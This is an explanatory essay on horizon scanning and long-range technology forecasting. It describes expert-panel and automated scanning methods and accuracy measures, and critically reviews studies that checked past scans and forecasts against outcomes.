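# The track record of technology horizon scanning and whether AI can improve it

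## What horizon scanning is and how a scan is run

Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of developments that are not yet widely noticed and may become important. Governments use it to look for threats and opportunities beyond the life of the current parliament, health services use it to learn which devices and treatments are coming, and conservation scientists have run a global scan every year since 2009. A scan usually produces a short list of issues with a brief summary of each. The people who commission scans hope to gain time to prepare.

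*Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2020) gives the European Commission's definition of horizon scanning, a "systematic outlook to detect early signs of potentially important developments", which includes matters at the margins of current thinking. Practitioners call the faintest of these signs weak signals, and the developments they point to may or may not grow. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, compares them to background noise that may turn out to be part of a pattern once someone connects it with other information. A weak signal can be an early scientific paper on a new technique or a tweet about a Tasmanian devil with a tumour on its face, an example given in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024).

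The idea comes from business strategy. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) started from the observation that most of the firms caught out by the 1970s oil crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems. Commentators had blamed a lack of such systems when sudden changes caught out large firms in earlier decades.

### Scanning, forecasting and foresight

A forecast puts a probability or a date on a stated event. In a scan, which comes earlier, people choose which issues deserve attention, often before anyone has stated an event to forecast. In 2019, for example, a panel of bioengineering specialists chose 20 issues, including edible vaccines grown in plants. The panel listed the subject as likely to matter within five to ten years and explained why. A forecaster would need a more specific claim, such as "a national regulator will approve an edible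 plant-made vaccine for people before 2031", and would give it a probability, say 10 per cent. In 2031 people can check whether that happened, but they will find it harder to agree on whether the panel was right to list the subject, and this causes much of the difficulty in judging scans.

Forecasting models also depend on the future resembling the past. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) explains that they project historical trends forward on a fixed view of how the system works, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the system changes. Foresight, the wider practice of thinking about possible futures to inform decisions, allows for such changes. Scanning is one part of foresight, usually the first. Cuhls argues that scanning alone leaves decision-makers with vague findings. Somebody still has to work out what the findings mean for the organisation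 and what to do about them.

People use the term "horizon scanning" loosely. In medical technology, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Mkwashi and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies*, report that authors define it vaguely and apply it to a broad mix of sources and consultations. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of how ecologists anticipate biological invasions, argues more pointedly that many studies described as horizon scans either list particular species that may arrive soon, which is short-range monitoring, or merely survey specialists about hot topics. Wintle and colleagues, in the 2024 chapter, use a broader definition that includes both "exploratory" scanning, which looks for new issues, and "issue-centred" scanning, which looks for further signals about issues already on a list. Success means something different for each type, because an issue-centred scan skips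 the hardest part, which is finding the issues.

### An expert scan, step by step

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) describes its procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it. Six experts recruited a panel of 38 people from six continents, 23 of them natural scientists and 15 from the humanities and social sciences. About half had taken part in a similar scan in 2017. Breadth matters because a panel can list only issues that one of its members thinks to propose. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that their issues reflect who took part, and that industry and policy-makers were underrepresented.

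Each participant submitted two to five issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact", and the organisers had 83 after merging duplicates. They had also asked for issues at a certain level of detail. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), the report on the earlier scan, explains why. A broad heading such as "regulation of bioengineering" covers dozens of smaller issues, so it tends to outscore any one of them, but it is already well known and too vague to guide a decision. The 2017 organisers circulated one example topic framed at five levels, from a whole area of research down to a single symposium, and asked for issues near the middle level.

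The participants then had about three weeks to score the 83 issues privately, from 0 to 1,000, without giving any two the same score. Each score had to combine likelihood, impact and novelty. Participants also recorded whether they had heard of each issue before, to help check whether familiarity influenced the scores. Private scoring keeps junior members from copying senior ones. Some people still mark more generously than others, so the organisers converted every score to a z-score, which is the score minus that participant's average, divided by that participant's standard deviation (the typical spread of their scores). Suppose one person averages 700 with a spread of 100 and gives an issue 800, while another averages 300 with a spread of 200 and gives it 500. Both z-scores are +1, so the two scores count equally.

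Participants' comments led to a few more mergers, and the organisers kept the 41 issues with the highest average z-scores. Averaging can eliminate an issue that only one or two specialists can judge. The 2017 organisers had guarded against this by letting participants rescue issues that were about to be cut, and they rescued two.

The organisers then assigned at least two participants, called "cynics", to research each of the 41 issues in more depth, so that the proposer would not be the only person in the room who knew the subject. In 2017 most cynics were not specialists in the topic they were assigned. According to Wintle and colleagues' 2024 account of the method, the hope is that outsiders bring fewer preconceptions, while the specialists will contribute their knowledge anyway.

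The workshop took place in Cambridge in October 2019. Only 25 of the panel's 38 members could attend, and those from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia were absent. The group discussed each issue for about ten minutes. The person who had proposed an issue could not speak until at least three others had, which stopped them from setting the terms of the discussion.

The organisers also secretly appointed devil's advocates to keep unlikely but serious possibilities from being dropped. They asked two participants to propose more speculative issues at the start, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six reached the shortlist and four the final 20. Kemp and colleagues call this disproportionate success, since an average participant would place about half an issue on the final list. Part of that success came from the number of issues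 the pair proposed. Four of their six shortlisted issues survived the workshop, about one more than expected from the overall rate of 20 out of 41.

After discussing each issue, the participants scored it again, still anonymously, and the 20 issues with the highest average z-scores became the final list. Eleven of these, including four of the final top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues conclude that deliberation changed people's views. It very likely did, but 13 of the original scorers did not take part in the second vote, which may explain some of the change in rankings. The scores alone cannot show which list was more accurate.

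The issues on the final list were barely newer to participants than those on the shortlist. On average, 69 per cent of participants had already heard of an issue on the final list, against 71 per cent for the shortlist. Some familiarity is to be expected, because specialists know things that outsiders do not. Still, Wintle and colleagues report from their experience of running scans that participants drift towards important, well-known subjects unless the chair is firm.

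The published list is not ranked. It groups the issues by when they may become relevant (within five years, in five to ten, or later), because the organisers did not want small differences in score to look like precise forecasts. They had also considered asking for separate scores on likelihood, impact and novelty, but decided this would add work for little benefit. They rejected the idea of asking for an uncertainty range around each score because experts judge their own uncertainty poorly. These reasons are sensible, but the choice makes the scores harder to check later. A score of 800 is not a probability and could mean either a likely development of moderate interest or an unlikely one with enormous consequences, so nobody can mark it right or wrong afterwards.

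### The Delphi method

This procedure descends from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed in the early 1950s. Delphi is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements from specialists. In each round, participants answer anonymously, receive feedback on the group's views and can then revise their answers. According to *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (Khodyakov, 2023), people often use the resulting consensus as a substitute for empirical evidence where none exists.

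Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, names three problems that arise when experts meet and talk. The person who talks most sways the group, though how much someone talks has little to do with their knowledge. Much of the conversation serves personal and group interests and has no bearing on the question at hand. People also feel pressure to agree with the majority. The Delphi method is meant to remove these problems through anonymous answers, controlled feedback and a statistical summary in place of a negotiated verdict.

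Summarizing a group's estimates by their median also has a mathematical advantage, because the median is always at least as close to the true value as half of the individual estimates are. Choosing one expert at random from people who seem equally qualified is therefore no safer than using the median, and is usually worse.

Dalkey tested the method on university students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-type questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the group's estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate. These results apply to horizon scanning only by analogy, because the experimenters could look up the correct answers, which is impossible for the matters a scan deals with. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, also found that answers converge from round to round, mostly between the first and the second. Convergence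 is useful for estimating a quantity, but in a search for overlooked issues it may eliminate an unusual but important suggestion.

The bioengineering scan keeps Delphi's anonymity and repeated scoring, but it doesn't aim for consensus and it has the experts meet. The Government Office for Science says a standard Delphi exercise needs 12 to 16 experts, three rounds of questionnaires and ideally three to six months, and the experts need never meet. Kemp and colleagues use a variant named IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate", and they cite later research in which sharing information between rounds improved accuracy. Their approach assumes that people can learn from a discussion without simply deferring to the group, as long as the votes before and after it stay private. A persuasive speaker can still sway the group, which is presumably why the organisers were so careful about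 who speaks first.

### Automated searching

The other main method starts with documents. Software collects papers, patents, news reports and social media posts, usually by keyword, and filters them for relevance. People then read what is left. Scanners of medical technology also search clinical trial registers, regulators' databases and funding announcements, and they choose sources according to how far ahead they are looking. In their framework for medical technology, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues use patents, laboratory research and conference papers to find the earliest inventions. Signals at that stage are plentiful but least predictable.

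Filtering takes up most of the effort. Cuhls examined 27 scanning programmes, which ranged from fully automated systems to networks of human scouts. In a Romanian programme, 17 master's students working in rotating pairs assessed 17,000 news items a month. They accepted about 2 per cent, roughly 340, as weak signals, and the programme selected the best 30 each month.

Australia's government has used a system of this kind, the International Biosecurity Intelligence System, since 2006. It gathers reports by searching for simple keywords such as "outbreak" and "dead", and registered users promote the important ones and demote the junk. Wintle and colleagues describe how it picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Further reports showed that other failed farms were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began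 decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

Software can search far more material than a panel can, and it searches the same way every time. However, it finds only what is already online, and much useful material is paywalled or confidential. Keyword searching also requires some idea of what to look for, which is a problem when the aim is to find the unexpected. People still choose the keywords and sources, so Wintle and colleagues seem too hopeful in expecting automation to free searches from the searcher's biases. More recent text analysis uses less direct clues, such as excited language about a new idea, or a growing use of abbreviations, which suggests that researchers have begun to treat the idea as established. Panels can draw on unpublished work and private conversations, but they require much more labour.

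### Counting successes and failures

Whichever route the organisers take, an issue can end up in one of four positions. The table shows them for an invented scan that named 20 issues, with counts from a review some years later.

| | Became important | Did not become important |
|---|---|---|
| **Named** | Success: 8 | False alarm: 12 |
| **Not named** | Missed: 24 | Rightly left out: no full count possible |

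A reviewer who has a cut-off date and a rule for what counts as important can fill in the top row by following up the published list. Even here, a warning that people acted on can look like a false alarm. If used equipment had never carried the oyster virus to Australia, the reason might have been luck or the new decontamination rule.

The bottom row is much harder to fill in. To count the missed issues, someone has to draw up a separate list of everything important that happened in the field, and its length depends on how finely they divide the subject. The issues rightly left out cannot be counted, because the number of things that did not happen is unlimited. A discarded long list would help in part, because researchers could follow up the issues that the bioengineering panel proposed and then dropped, as they could the ones it kept. But it would not reveal the worst misses, which are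 the issues nobody proposed. Wintle and colleagues note that organisers have rarely tried to assess the success of their scans and that missed issues still need study.

Poor reporting adds to the problem. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, checked 17 reports from Britain's national scanning centre for health technology. Fewer than four in ten included a full search strategy. None had a protocol registered in advance or included an assessment of how certain its findings were.

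Three measures summarise the table without using the cell that can't be counted. Precision is the share of named issues that proved right (8 ÷ 20 = 0.40). Recall is the share of important issues that the scan named (8 ÷ 32 = 0.25). Organisers can raise precision by naming only the issues they are surest of, and recall by naming almost everything, so analysts often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either measure is low; here it is 2 × 0.40 × 0.25 ÷ (0.40 + 0.25) = 0.31. Errors in the count of missed issues affect both recall and F1.

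Probability forecasts need a different measure. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives one event an 80 per cent chance and it happens, and gives another a 30 per cent chance and it does not, the score is ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) ÷ 2 = 0.065. A scan can be scored this way only if someone first turns its issues into dated events with probabilities.

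A forecaster shows skill by scoring better than a baseline, which is a simple rule such as "nothing changes". If one event in ten on a list happens, that rule, which gives every event a probability of zero, gets a Brier score of 0.1 × (0 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0)² = 0.10. An expert who scores 0.12 on the same list has done worse than the rule. For a scan, a fair baseline is a random draw from the long list. If 16 of 83 proposed issues later became important, random picks would have an expected precision of 16 ÷ 83 = 0.19, and the invented panel's 0.40 would be a real improvement.

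Lead time is the interval between a scan naming an issue and the issue becoming widely recognised or having effects. An issue named in 2020 and widely recognised in 2026 has a lead time of six years. The figure depends on whether the reviewer dates recognition by news coverage, scientific papers or new laws. False alarms have no lead time, so an average covers only the successes and can look impressive even if the scan was mostly wrong. Precision also tends to fall as lead time increases, because earlier signals are harder to distinguish from noise.

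## Published scans and long-range forecasts checked against what happened

Few people besides the organisers of the annual conservation scan have gone back to an old scan and applied such measures to it. Their series began with an issue that conservationists had missed. President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels in his 2006 State of the Union address, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm, which became clear only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon write in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that their field might have foreseen this if anyone had been looking. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, organised the first scan in 2009, and Sutherland, Clout and colleagues (2010) published the results in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*.

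### The first conservation scan, ten years later

The 2009 scan produced 15 topics. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, followed each one through a decade of scientific papers and news coverage. They judged the effects to be widespread for five topics, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

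The scan's precision is therefore 33 per cent (5 ÷ 15) if only widespread effects count as success, and 73 per cent (11 ÷ 15) if moderate effects count too. Sutherland and Ockendon, writing for a wider audience, say that almost all of the issues have become more important since 2009, but on the published grades that can be true of 12 at most. With only 15 topics, reclassifying one changes the precision by almost seven percentage points.

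Eight of the nine people who wrote the review and graded the topics had also written the original scan, and the ninth, Nancy Ockendon, helps to organise the series. They know the topics well and their grades may well be right, but they had to decide where "moderate" begins and had some interest in the answer. Outsiders could instead grade the 15 topics mixed with the ones the panel dropped, without knowing which were which. The dropped topics would provide a baseline, which is needed because scientists publish more papers every year, so many topics will look bigger after a decade whether or not anyone was right to pick them.

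The grades also don't measure recall. The panel could have overlooked another development as important as biofuels in 2009 and still received the same score.

Each annual scan now includes a short review, with looser rules, of the list from ten years before. Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, describe theirs as a summary of issues that were "correctly identified as increasing in impact", which leaves out most of the failures. They say that the adoption of electric vehicles has far exceeded projections. The 2015 projection was that 2 per cent of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020, and they compare it with the roughly 5 per cent of cars sold in 2020 that were electric. If the projection referred to all cars on the road, it may have been too high, because cars last for many years and the electric share of all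 cars lags well behind the electric share of new ones.

In the next year's scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues look back at six issues from 2016. They single out artificial superintelligence for its rapid development, but their evidence concerns AI tools that identify species, process images and sound, and draw maps. These tools are useful to conservationists but fall far short of superintelligence.

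Another of the six is unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. Nine countries and the European Union have since signed an agreement, in effect from 2021, that prevents such fishing for at least 16 years. The fishing did not happen, so one grader could call this a false alarm and another could call it the best possible result of a scan. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can determine whether including an issue in a scan affected its outcome.

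Even the stricter hit rate of 33 per cent may be good value here. Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget at £9,000, and a conservation charity loses little more to a false alarm than the time spent reading about it. The same hit rate would look worse in a field where each warning leads to expensive precautions.

### When drugs and devices arrive

Health services usually scan only two or three years ahead, and forecasts of when drugs will be licensed can be checked against the actual dates. England's national scanning centre, which warns the health service about new drugs, asks manufacturers when they expect to apply for a European licence and when they expect to receive it. In *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016) compared the companies' answers with the real dates for 123 new drugs, or new uses of existing drugs, that the European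 regulator authorised between 2009 and 2013.

A prediction counted as accurate if the event fell in the predicted month or in the month on either side. Companies correctly predicted 44 per cent of the application dates but only 24 per cent of the authorisation dates, probably because they have some control over when they apply, whereas the regulator decides when to approve. They got both dates right for nine of the 80 drugs for which the centre had both predictions. More than half of the predicted authorisation dates were too optimistic. A three-month window is strict, since a hospital planning next year's budget could tolerate a larger error.

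Doos and colleagues report in their results section that companies were right in 17 of the 63 authorisation predictions they made within two years of the event (27 per cent), and in 9 of the 45 they made earlier (20 per cent). With samples this small, the gap could easily be chance. The evidence that later predictions are more accurate is firmer for application dates, where the accurate predictions were significantly more recent than the others. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that 65 per cent of predictions made in the last two years were accurate, when 65 per cent is the share of companies' accurate predictions that were made in that period (17 of 26).

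The study covers only drugs that won approval, so its figures include errors of timing but no false alarms, such as a drug that a company confidently expected to be licensed but that failed in trials. The figures also measure the accuracy of the companies' predictions. Scanners rely on those predictions, but their own skill is in choosing which drugs to warn about, which the figures don't measure.

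Two conference abstracts come closer to testing those choices. Spain's national programme, which looks for devices, diagnostic tests and other non-drug technologies, identified 338 between 2016 and 2023. *RedETS Horizon Scanning*, by Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, checked which of these later received a full health technology assessment, a detailed report that helps a health service decide whether to adopt a technology. In a preliminary analysis of the technologies from the programme's three main sources, about two-thirds of the list, 31 per cent had a full assessment. The programme had identified each of these technologies three years before its assessment.

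The 31 per cent may well rise, because technologies that the programme found in 2022 or 2023 had little time to reach a full assessment. But reaching an assessment doesn't clearly count as a success, since the assessors may conclude that a device is useless. And if they use the scan's suggestions to choose what to assess, the scan helps cause the assessments that are counted as its hits.

Singapore's evaluation measured agreement with another agency. The country's scanners identified 1,703 medical technologies between 2020 and 2023 and completed in-depth assessments of 20. *Scanning the Right Horizons*, by Ng, Ju and colleagues, compared these with the top ten health technology trends that Canada's assessment agency had named in 2022, and found that 70 per cent fell within one of those trends. This is reassuring if the Canadian list was right, but the comparison did not include later outcomes.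 Two agencies that read the same journals and trade press can easily make the same mistakes. The 24, 31 and 70 per cent figures from these evaluations measure unrelated things, so they can't be used to rank the three systems.

### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

Technology forecasting has a longer record than horizon scanning. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is discouraging for horizon scanning, which is usually done to anticipate those effects.

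Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, produced one of the best-known later lists. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* names 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel grade all 100. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities independently marked each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent did. "Not yet" earned a 3, so a good idea dated too early usually failed.

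The panel gave its best marks to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, television broadcast directly from satellites to homes, and many uses for lasers. It gave its worst to human hibernation (for hours or days, and for months or years), the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles. The panellists differed greatly in how many forecasts they judged correct. They agreed most on plainly worded items such as the satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

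Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds, from 1:5 to 5:1, correspond to probabilities of 17 to 83 per cent, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave every item on the main list a probability above 83 per cent.

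If Kahn and Wiener had given each of the 100 items a 90 per cent chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and gave every item 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser admits that a milder reading is possible, partly because Kahn and Wiener also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future in their book. But they can hardly have meant "very likely" to describe something that happens less than half the time.

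### Why computing forecasts did better

Albright sorted the 100 forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 per cent or less in every other field, including biotechnology, health and materials. He attributes this to trends in computing that were already visible in 1967 and continued for decades: computing power was rising and its cost was falling. A forecaster could have done well by extending those trends, but had no similar trend to extend for hibernation.

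Forecasts of military technology show the same divide. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements from the 1990s about what would exist by 2020 (in a few cases 2025). On a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), forecasts about information technologies (sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems) averaged 0.87, while those about physical things such as vehicles, armour and guns averaged 0.65. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Forecasts about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons that fire directly at a visible target scored lowest, at 0.50.

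*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, although its data did not show why. Three teams grading different material have now reported much the same result, which makes it one of the firmer findings in this literature. The success of computing forecasts may therefore not carry over to scans for hazards in biology or materials.

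### The 76 per cent for military technology

Kott and Perconti report much higher overall accuracy than Albright does. The forecasts they assessed came from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report, a Brookings Institution book and a novel, *The War in 2020*, by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army graded the statements, with at least four graders for each.

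A statement counted as entirely true if someone in any technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it through tests, was selling it, or was using it, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not ask whether armies had adopted the system, because adoption also depends on wars and politics and they wanted to judge only the forecasts of technology. Graders could also give partial credit. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best.

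The result depends on what counts as right:

| Rule | Result for the 81 statements |
|---|---|
| Share graded more than half true | 73% |
| Average grade | 76% |
| Share graded at least half true | 81% |
| Share pointing to a promising, active area of research | 89% |

In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a 2025 summary for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. The lower figure in the top row of the table comes from their 2018 paper, in which 59 of the 81 statements passed a stricter cut-off that they tried while testing the difference between information and physical technologies.

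Several choices probably raised all four figures. Kott and Perconti left out publications with too little technical detail and statements too vague to assess, which is sensible for grading but excludes much of what forecasters write. Some of the remaining statements were easy to get right. One says that a missile will be "long range, maneuverable, and partly autonomous", which arguably described the cruise missiles that American forces had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Another choice worked against the forecasters, because Kott and Perconti shortened claims that something might be possible if research went well to flat statements that it would be available.

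Some statements on the list contradict each other. One is that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms, and another is that a combat aircraft will carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft. Two statements about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. A planner in the 1990s who read all five sources would have had to choose between the conflicting statements, and an average over the whole list does not help with that choice.

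Both authors held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, and they conclude that long-range forecasts are accurate enough to guide research spending. They acknowledge the largest gap, which is that they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that no one on their list had predicted. They call such a miss just as serious as a wrong forecast, because a country that fails to anticipate an important weapon may face it in an enemy's hands. The 76 per cent therefore measures precision, and the forecasters' recall is unknown.

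### Which methods came closest

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a much lower one from Fye and colleagues, who worked for the consultancy now called BryceTech. Fye and colleagues found that 38 to 39 per cent of technology forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those looking 11 years or more ahead. Much of the difference between the two studies comes from how they defined success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the stated year. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, so they counted a technology that arrived 15 years early as a success, which Fye and colleagues would not have done.

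Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the consultancy's rule to a wider collection. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, had chosen documents from the 1960s to 2000 that looked ten or more years ahead, on subjects from population to space travel. The analysts extracted 769 forecasts from 16 of them and checked 435. Most of the others were specific enough to grade, but the analysts ran out of time or could not find reliable information about what had happened. The 435 may not be typical, because some kinds of event are better recorded than others.

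A forecast counted as a success if the event occurred within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. The length of a prediction made in 1990 about 2000 was ten years, so the event had to occur between 1997 and 2003. A prediction made in 1964 about 2000 had almost 11 years of leeway on each side. If a forecaster named a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35 per cent) succeeded.

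The table below gives the rates for the main methods. It leaves out the 12 forecasts that Mullins set aside as outliers and two methods that had fewer than ten forecasts each. The last column shows how often the event happened within 23 years of the predicted date, which is a much looser test.

| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Happened within 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 78 | 49% | 67% |
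| Judging a trend without numbers | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Experts come last by both tests, but this is weak evidence about expert judgement in general, or about other scans that rely on panels. Nearly all of the expert forecasts come from one document, a 1964 RAND study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer that was an early use of the Delphi method. Many of its forecasts are hard to interpret. One was that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942, so the analysts assumed that they must be misreading it.

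The top of the table has a similar weakness. About half of the numerical-trend forecasts come from a single United Nations report on urban and rural population. Populations change slowly, and most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born, so the method may have done well because its subject was easier. Fye and colleagues also found numerical methods the most accurate, which supports the ranking, but in their data experts had the largest number of forecasts that eventually came about. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and numerical methods are best at predicting when. The last column above shows no such advantage for experts.

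The statistics do not support Mullins's conclusion that every method beats an uninformed guess. She estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time, then tested whether each method did significantly worse. None did, but this does not show that they did better, and the experts' success rate was only 17 per cent. Trend methods, models and scenarios did have rates well above 21 per cent, but the comparison depends on how the guesser is defined. Mullins assumed someone who picks a date at random from the next 36 years. A more natural comparison would be with someone who reads the newspapers and assumes that current trends will continue.

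The two BryceTech studies also differ on how accuracy changes with forecast length. Mullins found success rates of 34 per cent for ten-year forecasts, 33 per cent for 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond 20 years, without the steep fall that Fye and colleagues had reported. This may be partly because the newer collection includes slow-moving subjects such as population. The margin for error also widens with the length of the forecast, so distant forecasts are easier to count as successes than they would be under a fixed margin of, say, three years. Neither study settles how quickly accuracy declines with lead time.

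### Why old forecasts teach so little

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study for Open Philanthropy, hoping to learn how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He found its results, and those of the other studies he had read, hard to learn from. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists seven obstacles to learning from such studies.

The first problem in checking old forecasts is vague wording. The 1964 RAND panel expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use sometime between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is specific enough to check. The level was about 370, so the forecast was slightly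 too high.

Some precise forecasts are still hard to check because official statistics change over the decades, and a forecaster cannot know which ones will still be collected. For example, a 1967 forecast said the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers found two sources for the true figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted people from the age of 15.

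Forecasters have also rarely attached probabilities to their predictions, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is very well calibrated if they were 50 per cent sure of each, but poorly calibrated if they were 90 per cent sure. Kahn and Wiener are unusual because readers can roughly reconstruct their confidence from their remarks about betting.

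Muehlhauser's fourth obstacle, the lack of a baseline, may be the most damaging. Nobody in 1967 asked a group of ordinary engineers which of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations they expected, so we can't tell whether a score of 45 per cent was impressive. Occasionally a study's design allows a comparison with chance. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study whose participants predicted which of 18 possible developments in mental health care would occur over the next 30 years. They chose nine that would and nine that would not, and were right about 13 of the 18. Coin tosses would get nine right on average, and 13 or more only about one time in 20. The result is modest evidence of skill from a very small sample.

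The fifth obstacle is that forecasters had little reason to try hard to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever checked the forecasts afterward, and most of the forecasters can't have expected anyone to. A writer of popular books about the future may also gain more from making interesting predictions than accurate ones.

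It is also hard to say why one group of forecasts did better than another, because nobody assigned methods to subjects at random. The population forecasts in the Mullins study are an example. Finally, Muehlhauser questions how much we can learn from old exercises about forecasts made today for other purposes by people with different training. Tournaments with precise questions and stated probabilities avoid most of these problems, but when he wrote, nearly all their results covered five years or less.

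These objections matter most for the headline percentages. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable because the same graders applied the same rule to every forecast. That is one reason to trust the gap between computing and other fields more than any of the overall scores, though the computing forecasts may simply have been easier.

### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. Believers cite a few predictions that now look prescient, and sceptics cite a few that failed badly. In 2022 two writers tried to go beyond anecdotes and reached opposite conclusions.

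Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the use of long-range forecasts about AI against the charge that such forecasts have always been worthless. He drew on work by Arb Research, a consultancy that had collected and graded old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Their record was mixed, but Karnofsky considered it acceptable overall and saw no reason in it to stop thinking about the distant future.

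The programmer and essayist Dan Luu disagreed. To avoid choosing people whose record he already knew, he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check. All of them did badly. He rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7 per cent accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku's 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon's 10 per cent. Several others, including Alvin Toffler and Buckminster Fuller, had made too few clear predictions for him to calculate a percentage. Luu took this as evidence against current attempts to forecast the distant future as well, including those that Karnofsky relied on.

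The two graded different people, so both sets of grades could be correct. Luu's way of choosing names is more systematic because it leaves less room for picking winners. But it favors people who make bold, memorable claims, since that is partly how futurists become well known, and bold claims fail more often. Grades for government demographers would look very different, but the method leaves them out because nobody calls them futurists.

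Selection clearly affected the scores in Luu's second group, which Luu added for contrast and drew from people remembered for having been right. Luu acknowledged that this was not an independent sample. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. Caplan's score and Kaku's 3 per cent reflect the difficulty of their predictions as much as their skill, and the two effects can't be separated without a common set of questions.

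The grading rule affects the scores as much as the choice of forecasters does. Luu gave Dixon 10 per cent for specific predictions but thought Dixon much better than the other futurists on the big picture. A grader who gave credit for pointing in a promising direction, as Kott and Perconti did to reach their 89 per cent, would have scored Dixon far higher. Luu also praised Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders for an uncannily accurate vision of the future, even though the dates in their predictions were too vague to score. That judgement may be fair, but it rests on a looser standard than the one Luu used to give Kurzweil 7 per cent.

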